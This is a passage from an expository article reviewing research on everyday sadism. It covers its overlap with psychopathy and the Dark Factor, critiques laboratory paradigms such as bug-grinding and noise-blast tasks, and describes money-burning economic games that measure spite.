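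The nine correlations for whole scales average .61. By the formula above, a latent correlation of .96 implies that scales for the *same* trait correlate at only about .64. This calculation is rough because the models also included the SSIS, but it shows that psychopathy scales differ from one another almost as much as they differ from sadism scales.

This is strong evidence that what today's sadism scales all measure is the same as what psychopathy scales all measure. One scale or subscale, perhaps one about enjoyment, could still measure something distinctive. Because all the answers were self-reports, any general habit of playing down one's faults also pushes the latent correlation toward 1.

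The comparison variables also have limits. Psychopathy and sadism scores both correlated strongly and negatively with empathy (−.64 to −.76) and positively with interpersonal dominance (.63 to .70). But callous people and cruel people should both lack empathy, so the scales could show similar correlations with empathy whether or not they measure different traits. The correlation between sadism and dominance is more surprising, because Paulhus and colleagues had found no relation between sadism and general dominance. The SD4's focus on violent entertainment may explain the difference.

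### The case for two traits

Blötner and Mokros (2023) compared how psychopathy and sadism correlated with 51 variables. Between five and 20 of the correlations differed significantly, depending on the scales, which they judged too few to matter. In *A multi-study investigation assessing the potential redundancy among the Dark Tetrad*, Kowalski, Plouffe and colleagues (2024) read the same numbers as evidence that the traits are distinct, arguing that 20 out of 51 is not negligible and that the threshold was strict (p < .001).

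At that threshold, 51 comparisons between identical traits would produce about .05 false positives on average, so even five significant differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But with a large enough sample, a trivial difference will be statistically significant.

Kowalski and colleagues accept this, and in their own research they also calculated the size of each difference. The measure they used, Cohen's q, is

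q = ½ ln[(1 + r₁) / (1 − r₁)] − ½ ln[(1 + r₂) / (1 − r₂)]

where r₁ and r₂ are the two correlations. If impulsivity correlates .50 with psychopathy and .40 with sadism, q is .13. Values from .1 to .3 count as small.

Researchers tested four groups of students at one North American university, each with 382 to 830 people after removing careless responders. The students answered an eight-item version of the ASP, a 62-item psychopathy scale and detailed questionnaires on narrow traits. Measuring narrow traits could reveal differences that broad traits hide, since people high on different dark traits may all be impulsive, but in different ways. In one group, psychopathy and sadism differed significantly in 16 of their correlations with a general personality inventory, though eleven of these differences were small and the other five even smaller. In another group, they differed on 10 of 25 maladaptive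 traits.

Most of the differences, however, were in traits more strongly linked to psychopathy, including risk-taking, manipulativeness, fearlessness and several forms of impulsivity. This shows that psychopathy scales measure something that sadism scales don't, but a defender of sadism scales needs to show the reverse. Only a few variables were more strongly linked to sadism, including hostility and reactive aggression (aggression in response to provocation). Kowalski and colleagues had predicted that *unprovoked* aggression would be more strongly linked to sadism than to psychopathy, as one would expect of people who hurt others for fun, but they did not find this.

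They concede that psychologists have not agreed on how different two patterns must be to count as separate traits, and they call for experiments on behavior. Plouffe and Saklofske, who worked on this study, also developed the ASP, so they have a stake in its findings, as Blötner and Mokros do in those of their own study.

Kowalski and colleagues describe mixed results on whether sadism scores improve predictions that already take psychopathy into account. Sadism added something to predictions of cyberbullying, rudeness and mistreatment of others, but nothing to predictions of moral decisions or of judgments about who would make an easy victim. They distrust the method, because what remains of a sadism score after a regression has removed psychopathy may no longer be sadism. If both scales had a reliability of .85 and the true correlation between sadism and psychopathy were .95, less than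 a quarter of the remaining variation would reflect sadism that is separate from psychopathy. The rest would be random error, or psychopathy that the regression failed to remove because the psychopathy scale is imperfect.

Factor analysis better supports the view that sadism and psychopathy are separate traits. Johnson, Plouffe and Saklofske, in *Subclinical Sadism and the Dark Triad*, analyzed the answers of 615 students and found six groups of items: narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy, and physical, verbal and vicarious sadism. If sadism were only psychopathy, its items should have grouped with the psychopathy items. The physical sadism items did overlap somewhat with psychopathy, so the items on mockery and on watching violence were the most clearly separate.

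If physical, verbal and vicarious sadism items form separate groups, the analysis is evidence against a single trait of sadism as well as evidence that sadism is independent of psychopathy. Items can also group together because they are worded similarly, as Lasko's analysis suggested. Separate groups may still correlate strongly, so six factors among the items are compatible with a very high correlation between the underlying traits.

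The modest correlations among the SD4's subscales are weaker evidence, because *Screening for Dark Personalities* lists minimizing overlap as one of its goals. Paulhus and colleagues favored vicarious items over physical ones, regarding the vicarious items as "equally sadistic". Anyone who thinks that hurting people is more central to sadism than watching violent films will think this separated the traits by removing the part in dispute.

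The 2026 systematic review, which covers 18 studies with 12,302 participants, concludes that psychopathy and sadism overlap but that neither reduces to the other. One of the two earlier meta-analyses it includes found an average correlation of .24 between psychopathy and sadism (.22 for sexual sadism and .36 for non-sexual sadism). The other found .33 for sexual sadism. These correlations are far below .94, mainly because the underlying studies differ so much from surveys of students. Many studied prisoners, and clinicians rated psychopathy from interviews and files while other people or records supplied the evidence of sadism.

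Some prison studies suggest that sadism and psychopathy can occur separately in extreme cases. Among Canadian sexual offenders, 67% of those with sexual sadism had high psychopathy scores, but the rest did not. In another Canadian sample, one of 21 psychopathic rapists was classified as sadistic, compared with six of 39 who were not psychopathic. But sexual sadism may be a different trait from everyday sadism, so these findings can't settle whether sadism questionnaires measure anything that psychopathy questionnaires do not.

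The review adds little on everyday sadism. Its search terms centered on sexual offending, and it includes only three studies of the everyday form. It leaves out the 2023 paper by Blötner and Mokros, the four studies by Kowalski and colleagues, and Johnson's factor analysis. It rates the evidence on everyday sadism as low in quality and the rest of the evidence as very low.

In one of its studies, of 120 men in the Netherlands, SSIS scores correlated only .25 with the total on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. They correlated .40 with the inventory's self-centered impulsivity score, but −.03 with coldheartedness and .04 with fearless dominance. Sadism and psychopathy therefore appear to overlap most when the psychopathy scale concentrates on meanness, and much less when it gives weight to boldness.

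### The Dark Factor

The Dark Factor, or D, extends the argument to all the dark traits. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed it in 2018 by analogy with general intelligence, the ability many psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. D is a general tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so, such as "others deserve it" or "it's a dog-eat-dog world".

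On this theory, sadism, spitefulness and psychopathy are all "flavored" versions of D. People high in D might barely notice the harm they do to others (psychopathy), notice it and not care (Machiavellianism), or benefit from it emotionally (sadism). Benefits include pleasure and feelings of superiority as well as money, so a spiteful person who gives up $1 to make someone else lose $4 can still be pursuing a benefit, the satisfaction of coming out ahead. This broad definition of benefit lets the theory include spite, but it also makes it hard to imagine a malicious act that the theory would exclude.

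To extract D, researchers give people items from many dark-trait scales and fit a bifactor model. In simplified form,

answer = λ × D + γ × S + error

where D is the person's general level, S is whatever remains specific to the trait that the item came from, and λ and γ are loadings. The model requires D and S to be uncorrelated. The share of the common variation that D explains is

Σλ² / (Σλ² + Σγ²)

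If every sadism item loads .6 on D and .3 on a specific sadism factor, D accounts for 80% (.36 / .45) of the variance those items share.

In *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019) built a questionnaire for D from established scales for 12 traits. The initial pool had 184 items, including 20 on sadism from the ASP and SSIS and 16 from the Spitefulness Scale. They reworded about a third of the items so that agreement would not always indicate a dark trait. More than 165,000 people took part across seven samples, most of them visitors to a website who answered a random selection of items in return for their scores.

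After revising the pool, Moshagen and colleagues removed items that were weakly linked to the general factor, D, or nearly repeated other items, which left 118. They then used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly tests many sets of items, combines the best and makes random changes. It favored sets that measured D strongly, fitted a single factor and drew on all the traits. This produced a 70-item questionnaire and shorter versions of 35 and 16 items. D explained 78% of the common variation on average in the 118-item pool and 85% in the final 70 items.

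In the 70-item version, six of the 12 traits, including spitefulness and psychopathy, had no specific factor. The remaining spitefulness items had nothing detectable in common except the general factor, D. Sadism kept its own factor. This is modest evidence that sadism is not just psychopathy, although similar wording among the sadism items could also have produced that factor.

Moshagen and colleagues warn that the missing factors are probably due in part to how they chose the items. Items that measured something specific to spite were less likely to be kept. The same applies to psychopathy, since they deliberately dropped items about disinhibition. The 70 items therefore can't show that spitefulness is nothing but D. Moshagen and colleagues also define spitefulness as harming others "for pleasure", even at a cost to oneself. Marcus and colleagues' definition requires the cost but not the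 pleasure, so this may be a small case of the jingle fallacy.

A general factor also doesn't prove that there is a single cause. Several causes, such as low empathy, a harsh upbringing and a habit of answering frankly, could each raise scores on many scales and produce the same pattern. The evidence that D is useful for prediction is stronger. Hilbig and colleagues (2022) conclude that D alone is enough to represent how people with aversive traits weigh their own interests against those of others.

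However, D is less informative about the wish to harm. In the 2019 study, scores on the 70 items correlated −.43 with generosity when people divided real money with a stranger, and .34 with cheating to avoid a boring task. They correlated only .22 with willingness to give up money to make the stranger lose even more. Moshagen and colleagues call this last measure sadism, although it better fits the strict definition of spite.

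A sadistic person can also have a low total score for D. Suppose ten of the 70 items concern sadism, the most that the selection rules were meant to allow for one trait. After reverse-scoring, Leo scores 5 on all ten and 1 on everything else, for an average of 110 / 70, or 1.6. Carla is moderately selfish and suspicious but hates cruelty. She scores 1 on the ten sadism items and 3 on the other 60, so her average is 190 / 70, or 2.7. Few people are likely to answer as Leo does, because the traits tend to occur together, but a test for sadism ought to identify him. Moshagen and colleagues advise researchers who want to measure one specific trait to use a scale made for it.

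### Detecting pleasure in suffering

The dispute hardly matters to an employer who wants to avoid callous managers, who would reject mostly the same people using a psychopathy scale, a sadism scale or D. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a callous person also enjoys other people's suffering. A prison guard who ignores a prisoner's screams and one who stays to listen because he enjoys them might both agree that they have hurt people "because I could". Both could get a high total on a sadism scale, so a high total is good evidence of callousness but much weaker evidence of pleasure.

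Blötner and colleagues found that existing sadism scales are redundant with psychopathy scales, but many of the sadism items never mention enjoyment, so better items could help. A tester could give both kinds of scale, score the items about enjoying real people's pain separately, and compare people who are equally callous but differ in how much they say they enjoy causing pain.

Large surveys of students are poorly suited to testing whether sadism differs from psychopathy. Because so few students score high on either trait, the correlation between the two mainly reflects differences between kind people and slightly unkind ones. It could be very high even if the traits differed among the few high scorers. A more direct test would be to recruit several hundred people with high psychopathy scores, measure how much they enjoy suffering, and check whether those who enjoy it more are more likely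 to go out of their way to hurt someone when it brings no other reward. Buckels and colleagues found in their 2013 experiments that sadism scores predicted some cruelty that the Dark Triad did not. This gives some reason to expect a difference, but the experiments were not designed to compare equally callous people.

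## Killing insects and blasting opponents with noise

While questionnaires ask people whether they enjoy hurting others, laboratory tasks give them an apparent chance to do it. Buckels first reported the two experiments mentioned earlier, one with pill bugs and one with blasts of noise, in a master's thesis, *The pleasures of hurting others* (2012). Buckels and colleagues published the experiments the following year, and several later studies of everyday sadism use their methods.

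### Four unpleasant jobs

In the first experiment, the researchers told 71 psychology students that the study was about personality and tolerance for challenging jobs. Each student had to choose one of four jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring pain from ice water. All four were unpleasant by design. If one had been pleasant, nearly everyone would have chosen it, and students who wanted to kill bugs would have had no socially acceptable reason for doing so.

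Students who chose to kill received a modified coffee grinder and three cups, each holding a live pill bug and labeled with its name, Muffin, Ike or Tootsie. They were told to drop the bugs into the machine, starting with Muffin, force down the cover and grind. The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, so none were harmed. Students who chose to assist with the killing only had to hand the cups to the experimenter. Some students tried to kill all three bugs, while others stopped after one or two. Those who had picked toilets or ice water learned afterward that they didn't have to do it.

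Nineteen students (26.8%) chose to kill the bugs and another 19 chose to assist. Twenty-four (33.8%) chose the toilets and nine (12.7%) chose the ice water. More than half of an ordinary group of students chose to kill bugs or help kill them, so the choice alone is a poor sign of cruelty. The experiment is informative only if students who made the crueler choices also had higher sadism scores.

People with higher sadism scores tended to make more sadistic choices. Buckels and colleagues ranked killing bugs as the most sadistic choice, followed by assisting with the killing, and then by cleaning toilets and enduring ice water, which they ranked equally. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each additional point on the SSIS, a ten-item sadism scale, multiplied the odds of a more sadistic choice by 3.41, with Dark Triad scores, gender and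 fear of bugs held constant.

A whole point is a large difference on a scale where most people score near the minimum. For a difference of one standard deviation, the odds of choosing to kill rose by a factor of 2.10. A student with a 27% chance of making that choice, about the average for the sample, has odds of .27 / .73, or .37. A student one standard deviation higher on the scale would have odds of .37 × 2.10, or .78, which is a chance of about 44%.

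The estimate of 3.41 is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.09 to 10.76, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large. Buckels and colleagues disclose in a footnote that without controls for gender and fear of bugs, the odds ratio drops to 2.39 and is no longer statistically significant (p = .10). Controlling for fear of bugs makes sense, because a cruel student with a phobia would avoid the grinder. But a result that depends on the choice of controls needs to be tested in a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

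The experiment counted against one rival explanation, that high scorers are just less easily disgusted. Sadism scores were unrelated to a measure of how easily people feel disgust (r = .02), and adding that measure to the model left the odds ratio almost unchanged at 3.37.

Afterward, the students rated how happy, excited and aroused they felt, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into a pleasure score. Among students high in sadism, those who had killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who had not (p = .006). Students low in sadism showed no such difference. Students who killed more bugs also reported more pleasure.

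Sadistic pleasure is only one possible explanation for this result. Participants didn't rate their mood beforehand, so the killers may have arrived in better spirits. "Excited" and "aroused" could also describe someone who is rattled after crushing an animal. High scorers tended to report *less* pleasure than low scorers overall, though this could easily be chance (p = .13). Buckels and colleagues suggest that high scorers who chose not to kill bugs may have regretted it, or that sadistic people use cruelty to make up for a low baseline of positive feeling. The data fit both ideas, but the study didn't test either.

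### An opponent who never retaliates

In the second experiment, another 71 students played eight rounds of a computer game against someone they believed was a student of the same sex in another room. Whoever pressed a button faster could blast the loser with white noise for up to five seconds, at a level from 0 (silence) to 10 (90 decibels). An audio feed, supposedly from the other room, made the opponent seem real. The opponent was actually a program that let each student win six rounds and always set its own blast to 0. The students could see this setting, so after the first round the opponent appeared to be choosing not to hurt them, and they had nothing to retaliate for.

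Of the students, 32 could blast their opponent without doing any work. Before each blast, the other 39 had to count how often a certain letter appeared in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text. The task was easy but tedious, and they could skip it and not blast the opponent. Buckels and colleagues predicted that psychopathic students would hurt the opponent when it took no work, but that only sadistic students would work to do it.

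The table gives the correlations between personality and behavior, with gender held constant. The sadism scores come from the VAST's direct items.

| Trait | Strength of free blasts | Later free blasts, allowing for the first | Times worked for a blast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadism | .57 | .42 | .40 |
| Psychopathy | .62 | .22 | .22 |
| Narcissism | .39 | .07 | −.04 |
| Machiavellianism | .12 | −.05 | .04 |
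| Empathic concern | −.38 | −.09 | −.35 |

When participants could blast an opponent with noise without doing extra work first, psychopathy predicted blasting at least as well as sadism did. Each also predicted blasting independently of the other, which is some evidence that the two questionnaires measure different things.

The middle column covers how students reacted when they learned that the opponent was harmless. The statistic doesn't support Buckels and colleagues' conclusion that only sadistic students increased their attack at that point. It compares each student's later blasts with the level predicted from their first. Suppose everyone begins at level 6, and most students then drop to 2 while the sadistic ones drop to 4. The correlation would be positive because the sadistic students were more aggressive than predicted, even though every student had reduced their attack.

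The last column is the basis for the paper's best-known claim, that only sadists were willing to work to hurt an innocent person. In a regression with all four dark traits and gender, sadism was the strongest predictor, but it fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .08). Without gender, p rose to .14, a result that a footnote describes as the same. The correlation was .40 for sadism and .22 for psychopathy, but with so few students, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

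The number of students behind this result is also uncertain. In a regression, the degrees of freedom are

df = n − k − 1

where n is the number of people and k the number of predictors. Buckels and colleagues report 21 degrees of freedom with five predictors, which implies 27 students, not the 39 assigned to the condition. The same calculation for the other condition gives 32, exactly the number assigned.

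The correlations also seem to be based on 27 students rather than 39. The article's table marks the −.35 correlation for empathic concern as significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. With 39 students, its p-value would be about .03, which is significant at both levels. With 27, it would be about .08, which matches the table.

The article doesn't explain why the other 12 students are missing from the analysis. If a computer fault lost their data at random, the main harm would be a smaller sample. But if the analysis left out students who never tried to blast anyone, the result would apply only to people already inclined to aggression. Even without such a bias, the 95% interval around the correlation of .40 is wide with only 27 students, running from roughly .02 to .68.

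Working to hurt a stranger for no gain also comes close to the strict definition of spite, since the student gives up time and effort. The students didn't rate their enjoyment in this experiment, so it's unclear whether they worked because they enjoyed hurting someone or just thought the harm was worth the effort. Economic games make the sacrifice easier to measure because players give up money.

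### How to score a noise blast

Buckels and colleagues modified a task that aggression researchers have used for decades. In 1967, Taylor had people set electric shocks for an opponent they believed they were playing. Later researchers replaced the shocks with noise, and this version, the competitive reaction time task, became the most common laboratory measure of aggression. Usually the opponent blasts back, and players set both the volume and duration of the noise over 25 or 30 rounds. The researcher then has to turn each player's 50 or 60 settings into a score.

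Researchers have never agreed on how to score the noise settings. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, found at least 13 methods in published work, sometimes several used by the same researchers. Some researchers used only the first round, because players had not yet received any noise. Others averaged the volume over all rounds, multiplied volume by duration, or counted how often a player chose a volume of 8 or more. One pair of researchers calculated four scores, found a significant difference on only one and still described the findings as convergent.

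Scoring noise blasts by volume rather than duration can reverse the ranking of two people. If Ana always sets the volume to 9 and the duration to 1, while Ben always sets the volume to 5 and the duration to 4, Ana ranks higher by volume and Ben ranks higher by duration.

| Scoring method | Ana | Ben | Who seems more aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average volume | 9 | 5 | Ana |
| Volume settings of 8 or more, out of 25 | 25 | 0 | Ana |
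| Volume plus duration, first round | 10 | 9 | Ana |
| Average duration | 1 | 4 | Ben |
| Volume × duration | 9 | 20 | Ben |
| Volume × √duration | 9 | 10 | Ben |

Researchers have used versions of all six methods, and none is obviously wrong. It is unclear whether a short, very loud blast is crueler than a long, moderate one.

To test how much this matters with real players, Elson and colleagues took data from three video game experiments they had been involved in and scored each in the various published ways. Effect sizes and significance levels differed greatly between methods, and the methods could lead to contradictory conclusions about the same data.

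A researcher who tries several methods and reports only the one that gives a significant result will therefore find effects that don't exist. With no real effect and 13 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − .95¹³, or 49%. The real figure would be lower, because scores from the same blasts overlap, but still above 5%.

Warburton and Bushman (2019), in *The competitive reaction time task*, defend the variety of scoring methods, arguing that a flexible task can test a wide range of hypotheses. This defense is reasonable when the hypothesis determines the score. For example, a study of revenge should score the rounds after the opponent has struck, and a study of sadism should score the rounds before. The defense fails when researchers don't explain their choice, and they rarely do, according to Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues (2021) in *Toward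 a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*. They cite a later count by Elson in which 130 publications used 157 scoring methods, most of them only once.

Lobbestael and colleagues pooled eight studies and analyzed the choices of 423 people who had played the same 30-round version of the noise task, in which players hear their opponent's first blast at the end of the seventh round. Factor analysis separated the choices made before that blast from those made after it. The two groups of choices were related differently to self-reported aggression and to narcissism, which suggests that they reflect different motives. The researchers therefore recommend reporting separate averages for unprovoked and provoked aggression, and they offer a free program that standardizes the task.

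This is a clear improvement for research on sadism, because the unprovoked average comes from rounds in which players have nothing to avenge. A single average over all 30 rounds would mix sadism with vengefulness. However, the pooled studies tested the scores against aggression and narcissism, not sadism. Lobbestael and colleagues also excluded 17 of their original 620 participants for choosing 0 or 10 in every round. People who do this may not be paying attention, but a test of sadism should detect someone who blasts a stranger at full volume in all 30 rounds.

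The new rule can't resolve the doubts about the 2013 experiment either. The opponent in that experiment never sends any noise, so all the aggression is unprovoked. But Buckels and colleagues scored blasts that required no work by their strength, and blasts that required work by how often students did it. Although these choices were sensible given the design, the .57 and the .40 describe different behaviors, so the drop from one to the other can't be attributed to the work.

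### Pleasure during the act and regret after it

In *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019) report eight much larger studies of the link between sadism and aggression, with 2,255 participants in total. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive toward both innocent targets and people who had provoked them. The link held after the researchers accounted for impulsivity, general aggressiveness and other dark traits. Because they had so many more participants, these studies support sadism as a separate predictor of aggression better than the 2013 experiments do.

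Several of the eight studies used noise blasts. In another, participants decided how much hot sauce a person who hated spicy food would have to eat. Chester, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), adds that sadistic participants were often just as aggressive toward innocent people as toward those who had insulted or rejected them.

The researchers also asked participants how they felt while being aggressive. Those with higher sadism scores reported more pleasure, which statistically accounted for much of the link between sadism and aggression. However, both sadism and pleasure were self-reported, and people who describe themselves as cruel on a questionnaire may later report pleasure to be consistent with their earlier answers.

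One of the eight studies gets around part of this problem. The researchers told half the participants that the noise had given the other person a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been only slightly annoying. Sadistic participants reported more pleasure than others if they thought the victim had suffered, and less than others if they thought the victim was fine. A general liking for loud noise, competition or winning can't explain this pattern, because both groups had done the same thing. This is some of the best laboratory evidence that sadistic people enjoy the victim's pain itself.

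The pleasure was brief, and soon after the act sadistic participants reported more negative feelings, such as sadness and anger. Chester compares this to a hangover and suggests that it might lead some people to look for another victim, as a heavy drinker might take another drink. This suggestion is speculation, since the studies didn't track whether participants acted cruelly again.

The timing of the ratings therefore affects the results. In the bug experiment, students rated their pleasure only afterward, when it may already have faded. Lobbestael, Wolf and colleagues (*Those who (enjoy to) hurt*, 2024) improved on that design by asking about pleasure both before and after. They gave 120 people in the Netherlands, most of them women and students, a bug-grinding task and a noise task in random order. In the noise task, participants believed they were disrupting another person's game, but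 the victim was an actor in a recorded video.

According to Dolan (2025), in *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure*, only 11% of participants (about 13 people) reported more pleasure after grinding bugs than before, and only 20% (about 24 people) reported more after blasting noise. Some of them may just have been relieved that the task was over.

Among the dark traits, psychopathy had the strongest link with pleasure. People high in coldheartedness, one of its components, reported a greater increase in pleasure after grinding bugs but did not grind more of them, so counting bugs alone would have missed this link. Coldheartedness also correlated with self-reported sadism, whereas the earlier study of Dutch men found almost no correlation. The samples were very different, and it is hard to know which result is typical until someone repeats the comparison.

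If the coldest people also enjoy killing more, psychopathy and sadism may be closer than their definitions imply. Or cold people may simply lack the distress that spoils the experience for everyone else. They might then find killing the bugs mildly exciting, as many people find popping bubble wrap satisfying, without being interested in the bugs' suffering. Researchers could help separate these explanations by telling some participants that the bugs die instantly and others that they die slowly.

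Killing can also improve people's mood regardless of their personality. In a bug-grinding study described in Lobbestael and colleagues' 2023 review, researchers told participants to begin by killing either one bug or five, and those who killed five showed a more favorable change in mood. The researchers set the number, so differences in sadism are an unlikely explanation. Lobbestael and colleagues think repeated cruelty may dull people's reactions and eventually make harm enjoyable. Participants who had just killed five bugs on request may also have wanted to believe that it wasn't so bad. Either way, the finding weakens the claim that students in the 2013 experiment felt more pleasure after killing more bugs because they were sadistic.

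Studies of pleasure also need a harmless comparison. *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* reports an experiment in which people played either a violent or a nonviolent game. Those with higher sadism scores were in a better mood afterward, whichever game they played. The only difference was in negative mood, which was lower among sadistic players after the violent game but not after the nonviolent one. Without the nonviolent game, the researchers could have mistaken the better mood for enjoyment of violence.

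In a more recent task, described in *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad* (2025), participants could earn points by choosing to look at unpleasant images. People high in sadism chose the images for fewer points than others did, even after the researchers controlled for the other three dark traits. The task doesn't require participants to report whether they enjoyed the images. But looking at a picture harms nobody, so the task measures vicarious sadism at most, and curiosity about gruesome images could produce the same choices.

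### Boredom and the lack of anything else to do

A person's situation can matter as much as their score. In surveys of 1,780 people, Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues (*On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, 2020) found that people who are easily bored report more sadistic tendencies. They found the same link among online trolls, soldiers and parents. In experiments with 4,097 participants, they then made people bored on purpose.

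In one of these experiments, described by the British Psychological Society, researchers took away the phones of 129 people and left each of them in a cubicle with a 20-minute film. Some watched a waterfall, chosen to be dull, and others watched a documentary about the Alps. Each person also had three maggots in named cups and a modified coffee grinder, and could shred the maggots during the film. Across the experiments, bored participants were more likely to kill the animals or to destroy money that other participants had earned.

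Pfattheicher and colleagues also varied whether people had anything else to do. When several other activities were available, boredom led to cruelty only among people with high sadism scores. When there were no alternatives, boredom made even people with low scores crueler.

If cruelty is the only diversion available, a test of sadism will partly measure how bored people are. The four jobs in the bug experiment gave students a real choice, so their decisions should reflect personality more closely. In a noise game, participants can only blast the opponent or not. The students who counted letters to earn their blasts also had a boring task, and boredom may have made some of them more aggressive, though they could have avoided the counting by sparing the opponent.

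### Bugs, people and victims who don't exist

It is far from clear that killing a pill bug is a good measure of cruelty toward humans. People routinely kill insects in their kitchens and gardens. The names and the crunching sound were meant to make the bugs seem more like victims, but a student could still see the task as pest control, which is how the experimenter had presented it. Willingness to kill the bugs may depend more on whether a person thinks insects can suffer than on whether that person enjoys making others suffer.

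Buckels and colleagues acknowledge that enjoyment of killing bugs may not extend to hurting people, but reply that people with the same sadistic personalities also went out of their way to hurt a human victim. The two experiments used different students and different sadism questionnaires, however, so they can't show that the same individuals would do both. The 2024 experiment by Lobbestael and colleagues gave both tasks to the same people and found that coldheartedness was distinctively linked to pleasure only in the bug task, so the tasks are evidently not interchangeable.

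The noise game tests willingness to hurt a person only if participants believe their opponent is real. Lobbestael and colleagues list the tricks researchers use to convince them, including introductions to a supposed opponent, fake connection screens, random delays while the opponent "decides", and experimenters who pretend to check on progress in the next room. Psychology students, who make up many of the samples, are the people most likely to have heard of such tricks. Buckels and colleagues don't report how many of their students were suspicious. Students who saw through the story could blast noise without any cruelty, or could be cruel but hold back because there was no one to hurt.

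The hidden disbelief may explain why one experiment failed. In the second half of the dissertation discussed earlier, Lasko had 220 students play a point-subtraction game online against 12 supposed opponents. In each of 50 rounds, players could earn points, protect their own or take points from the opponent. Some opponents stole often and others never did, which made it hard to keep track of whom to retaliate against. In half of the rounds, players could also win money. Lasko expected psychopathic players to steal more when money was at stake, and sadistic players to steal equally with or without it because they would enjoy the harm itself.

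The egocentric and antisocial sides of psychopathy predicted how often people stole, but none of Lasko's four sadism factors did. Players rated their opponents' suffering at an average of only 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. If sadistic people enjoy harm only when the victim suffers, as Chester and colleagues found, a game in which opponents barely seem to suffer gives them little reason to be cruel. This explanation is plausible, but Lasko had expected the game to work, and a theory can't be disproved if every failed test can be blamed on an unconvincing victim. A fair test would run the same game with victims who visibly mind losing.

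In the hot sauce task, the harm is concrete and easy to measure by weighing the sauce, though participants may think of a spicy snack as a prank. In the voodoo doll task, the score is the number of pins participants stick into a doll that represents another person. The task takes a minute and needs no fake opponent. But participants know that nobody gets hurt, so the pins express hostility without showing a willingness to cause real pain. Someone may use many pins because they are furious with a partner they would never physically hurt.

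Direct replications of the 2013 experiments would help more than new variations, but researchers have mostly adapted the tasks instead. *Behavioral Evidence of Everyday Sadism in a Novel Sample of Chilean Students* (Córdova, Delgado and Fernández, 2018), for example, used games, images and videos from the internet in place of the bugs and noise, choosing them to match the CAST's three subscales. Its sample of 35 students was even smaller than those in the original experiments.

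Thomas and Egan (2022) carried out a meta-analysis of the link between everyday sadism and aggression. According to Science Times, they pooled 50 studies with 22,179 participants, most of them in the United States and Europe. A sample that large removes much of the random error that affects the early experiments. But all the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured sadism and aggression at about the same time. They can show that people who score high on sadism also tend to be aggressive now, but not that a score today predicts cruelty in five years.

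## Money games in which people pay to harm others

Students who counted letters to earn the chance to blast a stranger with noise gave up time and effort, which are hard to weigh against the stranger's discomfort. Economists instead measure both the sacrifice and the harm in money. Players in their experiments can give up a known sum to destroy a known sum of someone else's, so each choice gives a numerical measure of how much they want the other person to lose.

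### The price of harm

The simplest model of such a choice is

U = x + w × y

where U is a player's utility (roughly, how much she likes an outcome), x is her own payoff, y is the other player's payoff and w is the weight she gives it. A selfish player has a w of 0 and a generous player has a positive w. A spiteful player has a negative w, so she likes an outcome more when the other player gets less.

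Suppose she can pay c to destroy h of the other player's money. Her own loss changes her utility by −c, and the other player's loss changes it by −w × h. She will pay if −c − w × h is greater than 0, which means that

w < −c / h

Someone who pays $1 to destroy $5 of another player's money therefore has a w below −0.2, because each dollar the other player loses is worth more than 20 cents to her. Someone who would take one punch so that a person she dislikes gets two, as in the Spitefulness Scale, has a w below −0.5 if all the punches hurt equally. If spite was Mara's only reason for giving up $500 to cost Tom $500, her w is below −1.

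A single choice gives only an upper or lower bound on w. A player who pays 1 to destroy 5 could have a w of −0.21 or −5, and a player who refuses could be kind or mildly spiteful. Offering several prices narrows the range. For example, someone who pays 1 to destroy 5 but won't pay 1 to destroy 2 has a w between −0.5 and −0.2. If destruction is free, a player with any negative w will destroy money, so free games can detect very weak spite. But a player with a w of 0 is then indifferent and may destroy money arbitrarily.

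The model also leaves out every motive except a wish for the other player to have less. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of these experiments, use a longer formula. In simplified form, a player destroys money if

a + b × h + r + s > c

where a is the pleasure of the act itself, b is the pleasure from each unit of damage, r is the satisfaction of hitting back and s is the satisfaction of changing who has more. The simple model assumes that a, r and s are all zero and that b equals −w. If they aren't zero, a researcher who uses the simple model will mistake revenge, envy or the fun of pressing a button for a negative w.

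### Burning a stranger's money

In the original money-burning game, players earned money by betting, and some also received an undeserved gift that made them richer than the rest. Each player could then pay to burn other players' money, anonymously and with nothing to gain. According to Innovations Report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, 62% of players did so.

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001), who invented the game, found that a 10% higher price for burning another player's money usually reduced burning by less than 10%. Richer players lost more to burning, and many burners, especially disadvantaged ones, cared whether the victim deserved the money. These results look more like envy or a sense of fairness than spite toward people in general.

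Abbink and Sadrieh designed the joy-of-destruction game in 2009 to remove those motives. As Jeon and Mago describe it, two anonymous players receive amounts that are equal on average, and each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to destroy some of the other's money. In the open version, players learn what their partner did. In the hidden version, a random draw may also destroy money, so a victim can't tell whether the partner or chance caused the loss.

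In the first experiment, which ran for several rounds and let players destroy money for free, they did so 8.5% of the time in the open version and nearly 40% of the time in the hidden one. Players who happened to receive less money did not destroy more, which is evidence against envy as the motive. Abbink and Herrmann later ran a single-round version in which destroying money cost a fifth of the damage. About 10% of players destroyed money in the open version and 25.8% in the hidden one. The gap suggests that many people who would harm a stranger hold back when the stranger would know.

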